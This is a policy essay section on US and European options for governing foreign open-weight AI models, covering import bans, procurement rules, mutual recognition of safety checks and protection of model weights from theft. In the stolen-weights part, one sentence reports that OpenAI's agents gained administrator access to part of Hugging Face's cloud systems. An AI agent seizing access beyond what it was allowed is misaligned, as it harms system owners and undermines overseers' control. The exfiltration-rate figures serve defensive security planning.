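The House report examined three American companies that use Chinese models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that they chose the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise. At Airbnb, an assistant based on Alibaba's Qwen handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

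The committees' chairmen compare this with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small carriers kept buying its equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace Chinese network equipment. The comparison is a fair warning about delay but is little help in finding a remedy, because import rules normally apply to a sale or a shipment, and these cases involved neither. Airbnb runs Qwen on servers in the United States, and neither it nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one.

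Import rules work better against software that depends on its maker. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky, a Russian company, from selling its antivirus software to Americans or sending them updates. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, but a downloaded model keeps working. A similar ban would do more against a model that a foreign company runs on its own computers, because it could stop American businesses from signing contracts and paying for access.

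Procurement rules are more practical because they need no cooperation from China. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. These rules would influence any company that wants government contracts. But people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, so a supplier may not know which models its own product contains. The committees also want an American alternative, and The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

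Congress could also require American cloud companies to host only models that had passed a safety test. That would cover Airbnb's arrangement but not a company that ran a model on its own machines or a foreign cloud. It would also burden many low-risk uses, since a model that answers questions about holiday rentals poses much less risk than one that controls a power station.

Europeans have the same problem with American models. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, so the EU can use market access as leverage. Even so, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA, the agency in question, had to wait five months after Anthropic announced Mythos before it could test the model, but only about a week after GPT-6 Astra's release. Market access gives the EU less leverage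 over a developer that publishes its weights. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer in Ireland, told MLex that a ban might not matter if the model remained available online.

### What aviation and drug regulators accept from each other

Countries rarely repeat every check on a foreign aircraft. The Chicago Convention of 1944 requires its members to recognise each other's airworthiness certificates if the country that issued them meets international minimum standards. The United States and the EU also rely on each other's design reviews, so once one has certified an aircraft, the other usually examines only selected parts of the design. Because of this reliance, the FAA's mistake in certifying the 737 MAX spread to other countries. After the crashes, the EU carried out a more independent review and let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

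Drug regulators rely on each other less. The FDA and the EU accept many of each other's factory inspections, but each decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Britain's regulator, however, has been able since 2024 to decide faster by relying on an approval from the FDA, the EU or one of several other authorities.

An arrangement like the one between the FDA and the EU would suit AI better for now. Allied governments could accept each other's test results and security inspections, so developers wouldn't have to repeat them. Each government would still decide for itself whether to allow a release. Accepting another country's approval outright would require common pass marks, which don't yet exist.

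Requiring approval for foreign models would also require trust between governments. Carpenter and Ezell explain that approval works for drugs partly because regulators can identify the product and the company, and can observe the development and the tests. An American regulator could get that information about a British model through the British government. For a Chinese model, it would need China's consent to inspect the developer. China's own approval process would be a poor substitute because it mainly checks what a chatbot says. Fully covering foreign models therefore depends on an agreement between governments.

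### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the same thing as someone who downloads open weights, but the developer may not know about the theft. A licence, safety test or approval does not restrain the thief afterwards, so control over the model depends on how well the developer protected the weights beforehand.

Suppliers are one weak point. In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had reached Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, days after the model's limited release (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). Unauthorised access is less serious than stolen weights, because the developer can cut it off. A company's own agents may be another weak point. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

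The size of a model's file makes it somewhat harder to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10^12 bytes. A connection that carries 125 million bytes a second could send it out in about 2.2 hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from those servers to 1 million bytes a second, the theft would take 11.6 days, leaving much more time to notice it. The limit would hardly affect customers if the answers were text, since text needs little capacity. It wouldn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk, so the developer would also need physical security and would have to give few people access.

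In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described five levels of security for model weights, with the highest intended to resist most attacks by the most capable states. A licence could require a higher level as models became more dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the 2025 bills in California, New York and Michigan required developers only to publish protocols explaining their security measures.

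Rules should be drafted broadly enough that security duties also apply before release. Once stolen weights are abroad, the victim's government needs foreign police to help recover them, and it can never be sure that no copies remain. Customer checks at cloud companies might hinder a thief who needed thousands of chips, but not one who ran a few copies on private hardware. Beyond that, the government can only make attacks harder, for example by helping hospitals and power companies fix their software before someone uses the stolen model against them.
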